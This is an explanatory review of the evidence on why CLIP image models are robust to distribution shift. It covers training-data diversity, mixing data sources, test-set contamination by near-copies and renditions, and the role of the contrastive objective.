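A masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of a picture, showed more effective robustness than the contrastive methods, though still much less than CLIP. Fang and colleagues could not explain why it beat them. Its loss is not contrastive, so the result does not support the idea that contrastive training makes models robust, but it suggests that the training task can affect robustness somewhat even when the pictures stay the same.

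### How far the elimination goes

Fang and colleagues concluded that the training distribution determines CLIP's robustness "almost exclusively". Their experiments strongly support the narrower claim that, on the datasets they used, captions and contrastive losses do not produce a gain close to CLIP's. Applying this result to OpenAI's own models requires some extrapolation.

Although the caption-trained models had low accuracy, the experiment could easily have detected an effect as large as CLIP's. On ImageNetV2, OpenAI's CLIP is 0.26 above the ResNet-101 on the logit scale. A gain of that size would have lifted the model trained on all the captions to about 31%, but it scored 24.0%. On ImageNet-Sketch, the same calculation gives about 16%, but the model scored 2.7%. The experiment could have missed a small effect, or one that appears only with much more data. *Distributionally Robust Classification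 on a Data Budget* (2023) notes that these experiments took place at low accuracy, and treats the cause of CLIP's robustness as still open.

The more serious limitation is that OpenAI never released its 400 million image-text pairs, so nobody outside the company could run the decisive experiment of training an ordinary classifier on those images and checking whether it matched CLIP. YFCC-15M, a substitute, has about 4% as many images and reproduces only part of the effect. Averaged over the same four shifted sets, OpenAI's CLIP leads the ResNet-101 by 1.4 on the logit scale, while the YFCC-15M models lead the ImageNet-Captions baseline by about 0.3. If training data explain the rest, OpenAI's collection must differ from ImageNet far more than YFCC-15M does. That is plausible for a collection drawn from across the web, but these experiments do not test it.

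Testing causes one at a time can also miss combinations, such as language helping only when the pictures are varied enough. The YFCC-15M comparison is good evidence against that one, at least at 15 million pictures, because both models trained on the same varied photographs. But the combination of varied pictures and a contrastive loss could still matter. Both YFCC-15M models learned from varied pictures with a contrastive loss, since SimCLR is also a contrastive method, and the null result for contrastive losses comes from ImageNet alone. An ordinary classifier trained from scratch on the YFCC-15M labels could have separated the effect of the pictures from that of the loss, but the one Fang and colleagues trained reached only 5.7% on ImageNet after 20 passes, too low for a useful comparison. In a related study, *Caption supervision enables robust learners*, Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022)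 found that classifiers trained with a standard loss on labels taken from captions can be more robust than image-text models trained on the same data.

Even if the training distribution explains the gain, it is not yet clear which of its properties matters. Fang and colleagues credit greater diversity but do not measure it. All of YFCC-15M and a large part of ImageNet come from Flickr, so the source website cannot be the whole difference. But ImageNet holds only pictures that workers readily recognised, while YFCC-15M includes whatever people uploaded with an English title or description. The useful property could be a wider range of scenes, more drawings and other renditions, or the absence of regularities that ImageNet's selection introduced. This last possibility is close to OpenAI's cheating explanation, and the experiments do not separate it from diversity because neither YFCC-15M model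 trained on ImageNet's pictures.

CLIP's poor result on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, suggests that the coverage of its training data matters. Zero-shot CLIP has 88% accuracy there, and Radford and colleagues report that a simple classifier on raw pixels does better. They searched CLIP's training data and found almost no pictures resembling those digits. They think CLIP does little to solve deep learning's underlying weakness under distribution shift, and instead relies on a dataset so varied that nearly any test picture resembles something in it. Later controlled training runs in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) are consistent with this, since robustness on clip art and sketches rose as the training data included more visual styles.

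If CLIP's training data already cover sketches and household objects, test sets of such images are less out-of-distribution for CLIP than for the ResNet-101, and ImageNet is no longer the natural in-distribution test set for both models. Part of CLIP's measured effective robustness could then come from using ImageNet as the reference.

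## How the amount and mix of training data move a model off the trend

Fang and colleagues attribute CLIP's robustness to the kinds of images it trained on rather than their number, but larger datasets usually contain different kinds of images too. "More data" can mean more images of the same kind, more classes, or images from another source. Developers who trained models on collections such as Instagram's or JFT-300M changed all three at once, so their mixed results do not show which change matters.

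### More images and more classes

Taori and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of ImageNet that were 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 times smaller than the full training set, the smallest having about 40,000 images. Networks trained on fewer images were less accurate on both ImageNet and ImageNetV2, but they stayed on the trend line. They also trained networks on 500, 250 and 125 of ImageNet's classes and compared them all on the same 125 classes. Changing the number of classes affected accuracy but not effective robustness.

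These experiments don't show how a larger dataset with images from a new source would affect effective robustness, because every subset is smaller than ImageNet and contains only ImageNet images. Taori and colleagues suggest that extra data might improve effective robustness only once a model's ID accuracy is close to its maximum.

Later evidence extends the result to larger datasets. In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) trained CLIP models on 10, 50 and 100 million pairs from LAION-5B, a web collection of about 5 billion. On ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch, the models' zero-shot accuracies followed almost the same line at all three sizes. That line was above the one for models trained on ImageNet, especially on ImageNet-Sketch. The team thinks quantity might still have an effect over a much wider range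 of sizes.

### Six web sources and their mixtures

Changing the source of the data has a much larger effect. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models from scratch on six collections of image-text pairs. For each source, they varied the number of pairs and the length of training, which produced models of different accuracies and so a separate trend line.

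| Collection | Where the pairs come from | Pairs (millions) | Shifted sets where it stood out |
|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC | Flickr | 14.8 | – |
| LAION | Web pages | 15.5 | ImageNet-R |
| Conceptual Captions | Web pages | 9.6 | ImageNet-R |
| RedCaps | 350 chosen Reddit forums | 11.9 | ObjectNet (best) |
| WIT | Wikipedia | 5.0 | – |
| Shutterstock | Stock-image site | 15.5 | ImageNet-Sketch (best), ImageNet-R |

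On ImageNetV2, all six sources gave nearly the same line. Taori and colleagues tested subsampling only on this set, which weakens their evidence because the set barely separates even very different training data. On the other test sets, the lines differed widely, and no source was best on all of them. The Wikipedia data show that careful curation did not guarantee robustness.

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether mixing data sources combines their strengths, using 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION to keep the total at 15 million. The mixture's line fell between those of the two sources, and it moved smoothly from one to the other as the proportions changed. Using all 30 million pairs gave almost the same line as the 15-million mixture.

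A mixture of all six sources, with 2.7 million pairs from each, was less robust than the best single source for each shift. Nguyen and colleagues call this dilution, and it also appeared in ordinary classifiers trained without captions on mixtures of CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10. A mixture could still be sensible for a developer who cares about several shifts, since it may avoid each source's worst result.

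Averaging the outputs of two models, one trained on YFCC and one on LAION, gave the same accuracy trend line as training a single model on an equal mixture of the two datasets. Developers can estimate a mixture's robustness this way before training on it.

### Why a mixture falls between its sources

Nguyen and colleagues explain dilution with a two-class linear classifier like the one Miller and colleagues analysed, except that this one learns from training data. Each dataset has a direction θ along which its two classes differ, and a ratio r of signal to noise. The classifier learns the training data's θ plus a random error that shrinks as the number of examples grows. For pictures described by many numbers, the two accuracies are then related by

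Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ slope × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy)

slope = (cos(θ_ood, θ) × r_ood) / (cos(θ_id, θ) × r_id)

The cosine is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular, so it measures how closely the training data match each test set. The number of training examples multiplies both sides of the relation by the same factor, so it cancels out of the slope. Adding examples therefore moves a classifier along its line without changing the slope, which depends on the training direction.

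When trained on two sources, the classifier learns the weighted average of their directions. Suppose the ID and OOD test sets have directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and are equally noisy. Source A has direction (1, 0) and source B has direction (0.96, 0.28). The dot product of a source's direction and a test set's direction measures how well they match.

- Source A matches the ID set at 1 and the OOD set at 0.6, so its slope is 0.6.
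- Source B matches them at 0.96 and 0.8, so its slope is 0.8 / 0.96 = 0.83.
- An equal mixture has direction (0.98, 0.14) and matches them at 0.98 and 0.7, so its slope is 0.71.

Mixing averages the numerators and the denominators separately, so the result lies between the two original fractions as long as all the matches are positive. The table converts these slopes into accuracies, assuming that n pictures from source A give 76% ID accuracy. It uses source A's line as the baseline for effective robustness.

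| Invented training set | Slope | ID accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n pictures from A | 0.60 | 76.0 | 66.4 | 0 |
| n pictures from B | 0.83 | 75.1 | 71.4 | +5.6 |
| n/2 from each | 0.71 | 75.6 | 68.9 | +2.8 |
| n from each | 0.71 | 83.6 | 75.8 | +3.6 |

The last row shows why dilution alone is not a reason to discard data. Adding all of source A to source B lowers effective robustness by 2 points but raises OOD accuracy by more than 4, because the classifier has twice as many examples. Adding another n pictures from B instead would have raised OOD accuracy further, to 78.8%. Whether to add a weaker source therefore depends on whether more of the stronger one is available.

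The same reasoning suggests why filtering can help. LAION's makers used one of OpenAI's CLIP models to score how well each web image matched its text, and removed pairs with a similarity below 0.3. In the simplified setting, keeping the examples that best fit a more robust model moves the learned direction toward that model's. Nguyen and colleagues prove that this raises the slope, though not above that of the filtering model. They did not compare LAION with unfiltered pages from the same crawl, so the proof is only a possible explanation of LAION's quality.

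The theory covers linear classifiers with two classes, and most of the experiments used at most 15 million image-text pairs. Nguyen and colleagues argue that their findings should hold at larger scale because OpenAI's CLIP models, trained on 400 million pairs, follow the same kind of regular trend. They mixed sources only at random, and choosing images from each source for their complementary strengths might avoid dilution.

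### Where the quantity of pretraining data does matter

Ramanujan and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion, that data quantity is the main influence on effective robustness. In their main experiments, they pretrained networks on one dataset and then fine-tuned them, or continued training them, on iWildCam, the wildlife-camera collection, which has 129,809 training photographs. They scored the networks by macro F1, which accounts for both missed animals and false alarms and weights rare and common species equally.

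Pretraining on ImageNet raises the trend line for iWildCam. The team changed one property of the pretraining data at a time to see which changes lowered the line.

| Property changed | Comparison | Effective robustness after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Number of images | Subsets of 5,000 to 150,000 images, and the full datasets | Rose with quantity; 5,000 images gave no clear gain over no pretraining |
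| Detail of the labels | ImageNet's classes merged into 232, 85, 37, 17 or 5 | Fell slightly at 232 and again at 17; still above no pretraining at 5 |
| Subject | Only animals or only objects, about 600,000 images each | About the same |
| Classes against images per class | Four times as many of one or the other, at a fixed total | The same |
| Variety within a class | 4, 8 or 12 subclasses in each of 16 broad classes, at a fixed total | The same |
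| Source | ImageNet, iNaturalist (wildlife photographs), AI-generated pictures or fractals, 150,000 each | Similar for the first three, much lower for fractals |

Pretraining on only 25,000 images, a fifth of the number used for fine-tuning, gave a noticeable gain. This contradicts a general claim that quantity is irrelevant, but not the subsampling results, because the two experiments vary different things. Taori and colleagues trained and tested on one task, so a smaller random sample kept the same mix of images. Ramanujan and colleagues kept the fine-tuning photographs fixed, so adding pretraining images changed the balance between what the network learned from general pictures and from wildlife cameras. On this reading, quantity matters because it changes the mix. The LAION experiment supports this, since it involved no fine-tuning and the trend line did not move.

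The benefit also seems to level off. CLIP models pretrained on 15 million or 400 million image-text pairs and then fine-tuned on iWildCam fell on the same line as networks pretrained on ImageNet's 1.2 million images.

The result also does not extend to every shift. On DomainNet, which groups pictures by style, pretrained networks and networks trained from scratch followed similar lines for most pairs of styles. One exception was the shift from infographics to sketches, where pretraining helped, but merging ImageNet's classes into 232 removed nearly all of that benefit. The same change had little effect on iWildCam.

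The null results for variety need some caution too. Ordinary pretrained networks scatter fairly widely around the iWildCam line, so a small effect would be hard to see. More dog breeds in the "dog" class may also do little to prepare a network for a new camera's lighting and background.

### What diversity means and whether anyone has measured it

Researchers often say that diverse data make models robust, but they mean different things by "diverse". Ramanujan and colleagues use it to mean more classes, or more subclasses within a class. Nguyen and colleagues mostly treat diversity as the number of sources. They also compared caption lengths, image sizes and image proportions in 10,000 samples from each source, but these statistics give little information about what the images show.

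*Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (Sourget, Claßen and colleagues, 2026) lists five meanings of dataset diversity from an earlier taxonomy: the content of the data, the place of collection, the type of image or text, the people represented, and the backgrounds of the annotators. *Position: Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It* (2024) criticises dataset makers for claiming diversity without robust checks. It also warns against using a model's accuracy to check for diversity, because a model can become more accurate by using shortcuts.

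One direct measure is the Vendi Score. Researchers compute the similarity of every pair of items, arrange the values in a table, divide them by the number of items, and find the table's eigenvalues λᵢ, which describe how the similarities cluster. The score is

Vendi Score = e^(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The score acts as a count of effectively different items. A hundred identical pictures score 1, a hundred completely dissimilar ones score 100, and two equal-sized groups of identical pictures score 2 if the groups have nothing in common. The result depends heavily on how researchers define similarity.

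Sourget and colleagues tested whether such measures predict how well a classifier detects a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. They ranked five training sets by diversity and by the classifier's performance. For measures computed only from the training images, including the Vendi Score, the correlation between the rankings was at most 0.4. A measure of distance from a reference set did better, which suggests that resemblance to the reference images mattered more than variety. However, five training sets are too few to estimate these correlations precisely.

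*Exploring the Efficacy of Meta-Learning* (2025) used twelve image datasets and found that measured diversity accounted for 15–42% of the variation in test accuracy. Neither study measured effective robustness, so the claim that diversity explains CLIP's position above the trend still lacks a direct test.

*Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization* (2025) ran a cleaner experiment with synthetic pictures. It increased the number of object colours in the training data from 8 to 216 and tested networks on new combinations of properties. Networks trained with more colours recognised shapes much better OOD, even with a quarter as many training pictures, probably because colour no longer helped them guess the shape. Adding dog breeds would not necessarily break a misleading link like this one between colour and shape.

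Training on more sources can also help on some shifts and hurt on others. In a driving experiment, *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) compared training on one and two sets of conditions. With two sets, accuracy fell from 100% to 98.3% on the original conditions but rose from 60.6% to 70.1% on an urban test set, where an upward-sloping trend would have predicted a drop. Adding a third set lowered accuracy on another shifted test from 99.4% to 94.1%.

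### Recent work on data curation

Much of the recent work on choosing training data reports raw accuracy, which doesn't show whether the models moved off the trend. *Filter Like You Test* (2025) compares two filters, NegCLIPLoss and DFN, on the same pool of 119 million image-text pairs.

| Filter | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average accuracy on ImageNet shifts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| NegCLIPLoss | 33.3 | 27.3 |
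| DFN | 36.7 | 30.3 |

If the trend has a slope of 1 on the logit scale, the rise in ImageNet accuracy alone predicts 30.4% accuracy on the shifted sets. DFN's higher ImageNet accuracy therefore probably explains its advantage on those sets. The slope is an assumption because the comparison includes no fitted trend.

*20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that data curation raised average scores by 15.4 points on 11 benchmarks and by 7.2 points on nine benchmarks it calls "out-of-distribution", meaning that they were not used to tune the curation. These nine are not shifted versions of the same task, so the 7.2-point gain does not measure effective robustness.

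Curation can also favour the ID test set. *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (2025) objects to how Meta's DINOv2 and DINOv3 image models were trained. Their developers searched the web for images resembling those in benchmarks, and repeated some benchmark training images up to 100 times. The paper argues that this may leave models fragile on unfamiliar data. It could also lower effective robustness without reducing OOD accuracy, because raising ImageNet accuracy raises the OOD accuracy that the trend predicts. Searching for images that resemble a shifted test set would probably raise effective robustness.

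## Whether CLIP had already seen the test images or their styles

A training set collected from the web may contain images that resemble a shifted test set, even if nobody searched for them. CLIP's high accuracy on sketches and other renditions could therefore come from training on similar images rather than from an ability to handle new kinds of images.

Training data can overlap with a test set in two ways. With sample contamination, the training data contains copies or near-copies of the test images. With domain contamination, it contains other images in the same style, such as sketches of chairs when the test image is a sketch of a dog. Overlapping teams retrained CLIP on filtered versions of LAION in two experiments. Removing near-copies lowered accuracy only modestly, but removing renditions cut accuracy on renditions by more than half.

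### Measuring closeness to the test images

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, looked for near-copies in LAION-400M, since OpenAI never released its own training pairs. They measured the similarity of two pictures as the cosine of the angle between the vectors u and v that an already trained CLIP image encoder gives them:

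s = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

Image pairs with high similarity usually show the same kind of object in the same style. A test image's nearest-neighbour similarity is its highest similarity to any training image.

The team counted a training image as a near-duplicate if its vector was within 0.05 of the test image's. LAION-400M has near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images, and ImageNet's training set has near-duplicates of 0.04%. For the ImageNet validation images, the figures are 0.14% for LAION-400M and 2.67% for ImageNet's training set. Neither dataset has near-duplicates of any ObjectNet images.

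Near-duplicates alone can't explain CLIP's lead on sketches, because copies of 3.1% of the test pictures could add at most 3.1 points to its accuracy. But a training image can help without being a near-duplicate. The closest picture in LAION-400M is closer than anything in ImageNet for 98% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch and 88% of those in ImageNet-R, compared with 39% in ImageNetV2.

CLIP is also more accurate on test images that resemble its training images. It classified about 35% of sketches correctly when their similarity to the nearest training image was 0.38, and up to 69% when it was close to 1. That correlation could arise because common objects are both easier to recognise and more likely to have close matches, so researchers tested the effect of similarity directly by deleting training images and retraining CLIP. Deleting the images most similar to a test set lowered accuracy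 on it much faster than deleting images at random, while deleting the least similar half of the data did almost no harm. A model trained on the 100 million images most similar to six ImageNet test sets averaged 50.7% on those sets, compared with 51.1% for a model trained on LAION-400M.

### Equalising the closest matches

Those deletions removed up to 150 million images, many of them only loosely related to the test set. The main experiment was more selective and used the similarity gap, which lists how similar each test image is to its nearest neighbour in the training set.

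For each test image, the team deleted every LAION picture that was more similar to it than the closest ImageNet training picture was. For example, if the closest ImageNet picture to a test sketch had a similarity of 0.6, they deleted every LAION picture with a similarity above 0.6 to that sketch. They then added ImageNet's training pictures to the remaining LAION data, so the closest match to each test image was equally similar in both collections.

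They started from LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M without most of its internal duplicates, and trained a new CLIP model on each pruned dataset.

| Test set used for pruning | Images removed (millions) | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | ObjectNet (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7 | 59.7 | 44.0 | 23.3 | 72.9 | 50.2 |
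| ImageNetV2 | 0.3 | 68.8 | 59.8 | 45.3 | 23.2 | 72.6 | 50.5 |
| ObjectNet | 0.3 | 68.8 | 59.4 | 43.7 | 22.7 | 72.8 | 50.1 |
| ImageNet-R | 5.7 | 68.7 | 59.6 | 45.1 | 23.4 | 69.5 | 46.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 | 68.3 | 59.5 | 44.1 | 22.7 | 69.4 | 44.8 |
| All six sets | 12.4 | 68.1 | 58.6 | 44.4 | 22.2 | 67.9 | 44.1 |

The largest accuracy drop from pruning against a single test set is 5.4 points, on ImageNet-Sketch. Accuracy on the photographic sets hardly changes. The paper describes the combined pruning as lowering accuracy on all six sets, but in its table ObjectNet accuracy rises by 0.4 points. A difference that small means little, since ObjectNet accuracy varies by 1.6 points across the table's rows with no clear relation to what the team removed.

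Mayilvahanan and colleagues used the accuracy trend of ImageNet-trained models to predict that a model with 68.3% in-distribution accuracy would score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. The CLIP model trained without images highly similar to the test set scored 44.8%, about 31 points higher. With those images included, the gap was about 36 points, so they account for roughly 15% of it. They concluded that high similarity to the test images is not the main reason for CLIP's accuracy, and that CLIP "leverages its dataset scale and diversity to learn more generalizable features".

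The first half of this conclusion is well supported, but the similarity measure relied on a CLIP model's vectors, which may not capture every resemblance. Similarities computed with a larger CLIP model ranked the test images in much the same order (rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.93), but both models could miss the same resemblances.

The other reservation is that the procedure equalises only the closest match, not the number of fairly close ones. After pruning against ImageNet-Sketch, LAION still had 8.9 million pictures whose similarity was at least 90% of the maximum allowed, compared with 131,000 in ImageNet. A model can learn a lot about sketches from millions of fairly close matches.

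### Sorting LAION into photographs and renditions

The claim about more generalisable features is weaker, and several of the same researchers later challenged it. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) points out that deleting close matches leaves most of a style in place. To measure how much remains, the researchers built a domain classifier, which sorts pictures by style regardless of the object shown.

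They first labelled 19,000 random LAION pictures by hand, along with 1,000 from each of 12 test sets. Pictures with fine, realistic texture counted as natural, and those with flat or simplified texture counted as renditions. Mixed cases, such as collages or a tattoo on a visible arm, counted as ambiguous. One person did the labelling. When two others relabelled 3,000 of the pictures, the majority agreed with the original labels 93% of the time.

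The team then trained several classifiers on 13,000 of the LAION labels and chose one to detect natural pictures and another to detect renditions. They set strict thresholds, at which 98% of the validation pictures that each classifier selected were correct. At those thresholds, the classifiers found only 41% of the natural pictures and 35% of the renditions, so the strict percentages below are lower bounds. The default thresholds give a more balanced estimate.

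| Collection | Renditions, strict threshold (%) | Renditions, default threshold (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M | 7.9 | 13.9 |
| LAION-200M, pruned against all six test sets | 6.4 | 11.8 |
| ImageNet training set | 0.4 | 1.2 |

LAION-200M has about 16 million clear renditions, and the pruning in the 2023 experiment removed only about a quarter of them. The remaining LAION images were no more similar to any test image than ImageNet's images are, but the share of renditions among them was still at least ten times higher than in ImageNet.

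### Training without renditions

The strict classifiers produced two new training sets. LAION-Natural has about 57 million pictures, nearly all photographs, and LAION-Rendition has about 16 million renditions. The test sets also contained both styles, so the team cleaned them too. Of the 1,000 labelled ImageNet-R pictures, 22 were natural and 119 ambiguous. Photographs in a rendition test would inflate the score of a model trained only on photographs.

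They then trained CLIP from scratch on equally large sets with different proportions of renditions. The accuracies below are averages over cleaned test sets, five of photographs and seven of renditions. The rendition sets include ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and five styles from DomainNet.

| Training set (57 million pictures) | Photographs (%) | Renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7 | 17.8 |
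| LAION-Natural, 13 million replaced with renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| LAION-Natural, 16 million replaced with renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than a point. This is better evidence than the comparison with the random sample, which also has many ambiguous pictures from which a model could learn about drawings. On the uncleaned test sets, the same replacement raised accuracy on renditions from 22.0% to 40.5%, so cleaning the test sets did not create the effect.

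The result also held across training-set sizes. With between 4 and 57 million pictures, a model trained only on photographs was about 40% as accurate on most rendition sets as a model trained on the same number of random LAION pictures. Applying this to OpenAI's 400 million pairs is an extrapolation, but a reasonable one given how stable the ratio was.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also plotted the models against ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, CLIP trained on LAION-Natural lies much closer to the ImageNet trend than CLIP trained with renditions. Most of CLIP's effective robustness on these two sets therefore depends on renditions in the training data.

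The filtering did not control which objects appear in each set, so some of the improvement could come from LAION-Rendition containing the tested objects more often. The stable accuracy on photographs makes it unlikely that this explains a doubling. LAION-Natural probably contains a few renditions that the classifier missed. They would help the photograph-only model, so the true effect of removing all renditions may be larger.

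Still, an accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance on tests with hundreds of classes, so CLIP transfers some of what it learns from photographs to drawings.

### How many renditions to include

The team also varied the proportion of renditions at several fixed training-set sizes. They scored each mixture by its distance from the origin on a plot of accuracy on photographs against accuracy on renditions, which weights the two equally.

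The paper's text and figure caption disagree on the best ratio of renditions to natural pictures. The text gives 1:3 to 1:1, or 25–50% renditions, while the caption gives 1:1 to 3:1, or 50–75%. Only an even mixture falls within both ranges. The two names are probably reversed in the caption, because its numbers would match the text if they were ratios of natural pictures to renditions. The 57-million-picture results don't show which range is right, because their highest share of renditions is 28%.

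In a related experiment, which added renditions to a fixed set of photographs, models that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Photographs evidently teach a model something about objects that it can apply to drawings once it has learned from some drawings. A developer who wants a model to handle both therefore does not need as many drawings as photographs of every object. The best ratio would change if one kind of picture mattered more. Models trained on a mix of data sources usually perform somewhere between models trained on each source alone, which suggests that the trade-off would be gradual.

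### Why the two experiments agree

Both sets of measurements can be correct because deleting near-copies of the test images does not delete their style. The 2023 pruning left about 12 million clear renditions. In the 2024 experiment, the random sample of 57 million images had only about 4.5 million by the same strict count, yet its accuracy on renditions was nearly as high as that of the mixture with 13 million. The pruned dataset therefore had more than enough renditions to teach CLIP the style, so one would expect only a small drop in accuracy.

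This overturns the broader reading of the 2023 result for sketches and renditions. CLIP needs to have seen many drawings, though not a near-copy of the particular sketch. It may learn what dogs look like from photographs and what line drawings look like from sketches of other things, then combine the two to recognise a sketch of a dog. Researchers call this compositional generalisation.

*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) tested this possibility and applied it to the 2023 pruning result. The paper added DomainNet pictures in chosen styles to a training set of mostly photographs, then tested CLIP on sketches of a fixed group of classes.

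| Sketches in the training data | Other drawn styles | Accuracy on the tested sketches (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 19.5 |
| None | Yes | 30.1 |
| Other classes that are also answer options in the test | Yes | 28.1 |
| Only classes that are not answer options | Yes | 36.9 |
| The tested classes as well | Yes | 44.3 |

Training on other drawn styles improved CLIP's accuracy on sketches considerably, and adding sketches of unrelated objects improved it further. CLIP could then classify many of the tested sketches without having seen sketches of those objects, although a gap of 7.4 points remained. Training on sketches of other answer options slightly reduced accuracy, probably because the model learned the shortcut of assigning any sketch to a class it had seen sketched.

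The comparison with pruned LAION is imperfect because the pruned dataset may still have contained looser drawings of the tested objects, which would have made the task easier than true recombination. Recombination can also fail badly. On Quickdraw, a set of rapid doodles, CLIP's accuracy was 50.7% on classes it had seen as doodles and 1.7% on the others.

CLIP seems better at combining objects with each other. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP on pictures of objects that never appeared together in its training data. CLIP matched texts to the right pictures about as often for these new combinations as for familiar ones, and its success depended on how often it had seen each object separately. However, they counted an object in a training picture only if the caption also named it,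 so some of the "new" combinations may have appeared in pictures whose captions left out an object. They did not test combinations of objects with styles.

### Other attempts to find unfamiliar images

Retraining CLIP takes a lot of compute, so Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, tried to remove what an already trained model had learned about DomainNet images. They continued training it on ordinary image-text pairs while also training it to make its internal representations of DomainNet images indistinguishable from those of random noise. The resulting model's accuracy on DomainNet sketches was 45.5%, compared with 57.2% after continued training alone.

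But the procedure did not isolate a style. Accuracy on DomainNet's photographs also fell, from 80.7% to 73.3%, while accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell by only 0.8 points. The model seems to have gotten worse on DomainNet in particular and kept most of its ability to recognize sketches. Forgetting is therefore a poor substitute for leaving a style out of the training data.

Contamination also affects synthetic shifts. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found LAION pictures with the same kinds of blur, noise and compression that researchers add to test images. A web-trained model may therefore resist these distortions because it was trained on similar ones. They designed six distortions that are unlikely to occur online, such as rebuilding a picture from small tiles that each show something else. Models varied widely on them, but the best matched or beat the best of 19 human participants.

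That result counts against the idea that models trained on web images succeed only on familiar kinds of images. It does not show that web data caused the success, and we can infer little from it about natural shifts, because the distortions are artificial and the study did not fit an accuracy trend.

### The gain on photographs

Removing renditions from CLIP's training data made almost no difference to its effective robustness on photographic shifts. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that CLIP trained on LAION-Natural, which excludes renditions, was about as far above the ImageNet trend as CLIP trained on unfiltered LAION. This held for average accuracy over ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, and for each test set separately. ImageNet-A's filter inflates CLIP's lead on that set, but the other two sets have no such filter.

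Near-copies do not explain the gain on photographic test sets either. The unpruned model in the 2023 experiment has an effective robustness of +3.9 points on ImageNetV2, measured against the line that Andreassen and colleagues fitted. Effective robustness was still +3.9 after the team removed every training picture that was closer to an ImageNetV2 image than any ImageNet picture was. Pruning against all six test sets lowered it only to +3.4. LAION has no near-duplicates of ObjectNet images, and pruning against ObjectNet lowered accuracy on that set by 0.3 points.

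Fang and colleagues' conclusion that the training distribution drives CLIP's robustness therefore needs a different explanation for each kind of shift. The presence of renditions in the training data matters most for robustness on renditions. The property responsible for robustness on photographs is still unknown, although contamination by renditions has been ruled out and near-copies matter little.

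Domain contamination could also be subtler, since LAION may contain many cluttered rooms and odd camera angles like those in ObjectNet. For 63% of ObjectNet pictures, the closest match is in LAION-400M rather than ImageNet. Testing this would require a training set without such photographs, which is much harder to build than one without drawings. In the 2023 paper, Mayilvahanan and colleagues noted that even the category of sketches has blurred boundaries, and that it is less clear whether the pictures in a set like ImageNet-A form a separate domain that a classifier could remove.

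## Whether the training objective or language adds anything

Near-copies and renditions do not explain CLIP's gain on photographs, so the training objective or the captions could still contribute. The best argument that they do is that images alone do not determine what a model learns. A photograph of a cow in a field shows both a cow and grass, and the training objective affects which one the model relies on. Only comparisons between models trained on the same images can separate this effect from that of the data.

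### Two ways a contrastive loss could help

Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, developed this argument mathematically. They assume that a picture and its caption both express the same hidden list of features, such as "cow" and "grass", and that both encoders are linear. After training with a simplified contrastive loss, the match score between a picture with features z and a text with features t is approximately

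score ≈ Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ zᵢ tⱼ

where Cᵢⱼ is the average product of feature i in the training pictures and feature j in their captions.

The first mechanism is intra-class contrasting. Suppose cows vary a lot in appearance but nearly always stand on similar grass. An ordinary classifier only has to predict "cow", and the grass is the more consistent cue. A contrastive model also has to match each cow image with its own caption rather than another cow's, so learning how cows differ helps with the task.

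In the two-class version, the core feature (the cow) has an average of +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with random variation σ. The spurious feature (the grass) agrees with the class in a fraction p of the training pictures but only half of the test pictures. When the text is a class name, the score for the +1 class is

(1 + σ²) × core + (2p − 1) × spurious

With σ = 1 and p close to 1, the core feature has twice the weight of the spurious one. The table shows the resulting accuracies when the spurious feature hardly varies. The same formula gives the 93% and the figures for captions without detail.

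| Training | Grass agrees (%) | Grass misleads (%) | All test pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, captions describe each cow | 93 | 69 | 81 |
| Contrastive, captions say only "cow" and "grass" | 98 | 50 | 74 |
| Ordinary classifier | – | at most 33 | at most 67 |

No model could exceed 85% on all the test pictures. The ordinary classifier has slightly higher in-distribution accuracy, so the contrastive model's lead is effective robustness. However, the proof assumes an almost perfect shortcut that varies much less than the object. If backgrounds vary as much as cows do, the proof no longer guarantees that the ordinary classifier will fail.

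The second mechanism is inter-class feature sharing. Pictures labelled "tree" may all show green leaves, while bare trees appear only in the background of pictures labelled "wolf". The label "wolf" gives a classifier no training signal about those trees. If the captions mention the trees, a contrastive model can learn that trees need not be green.

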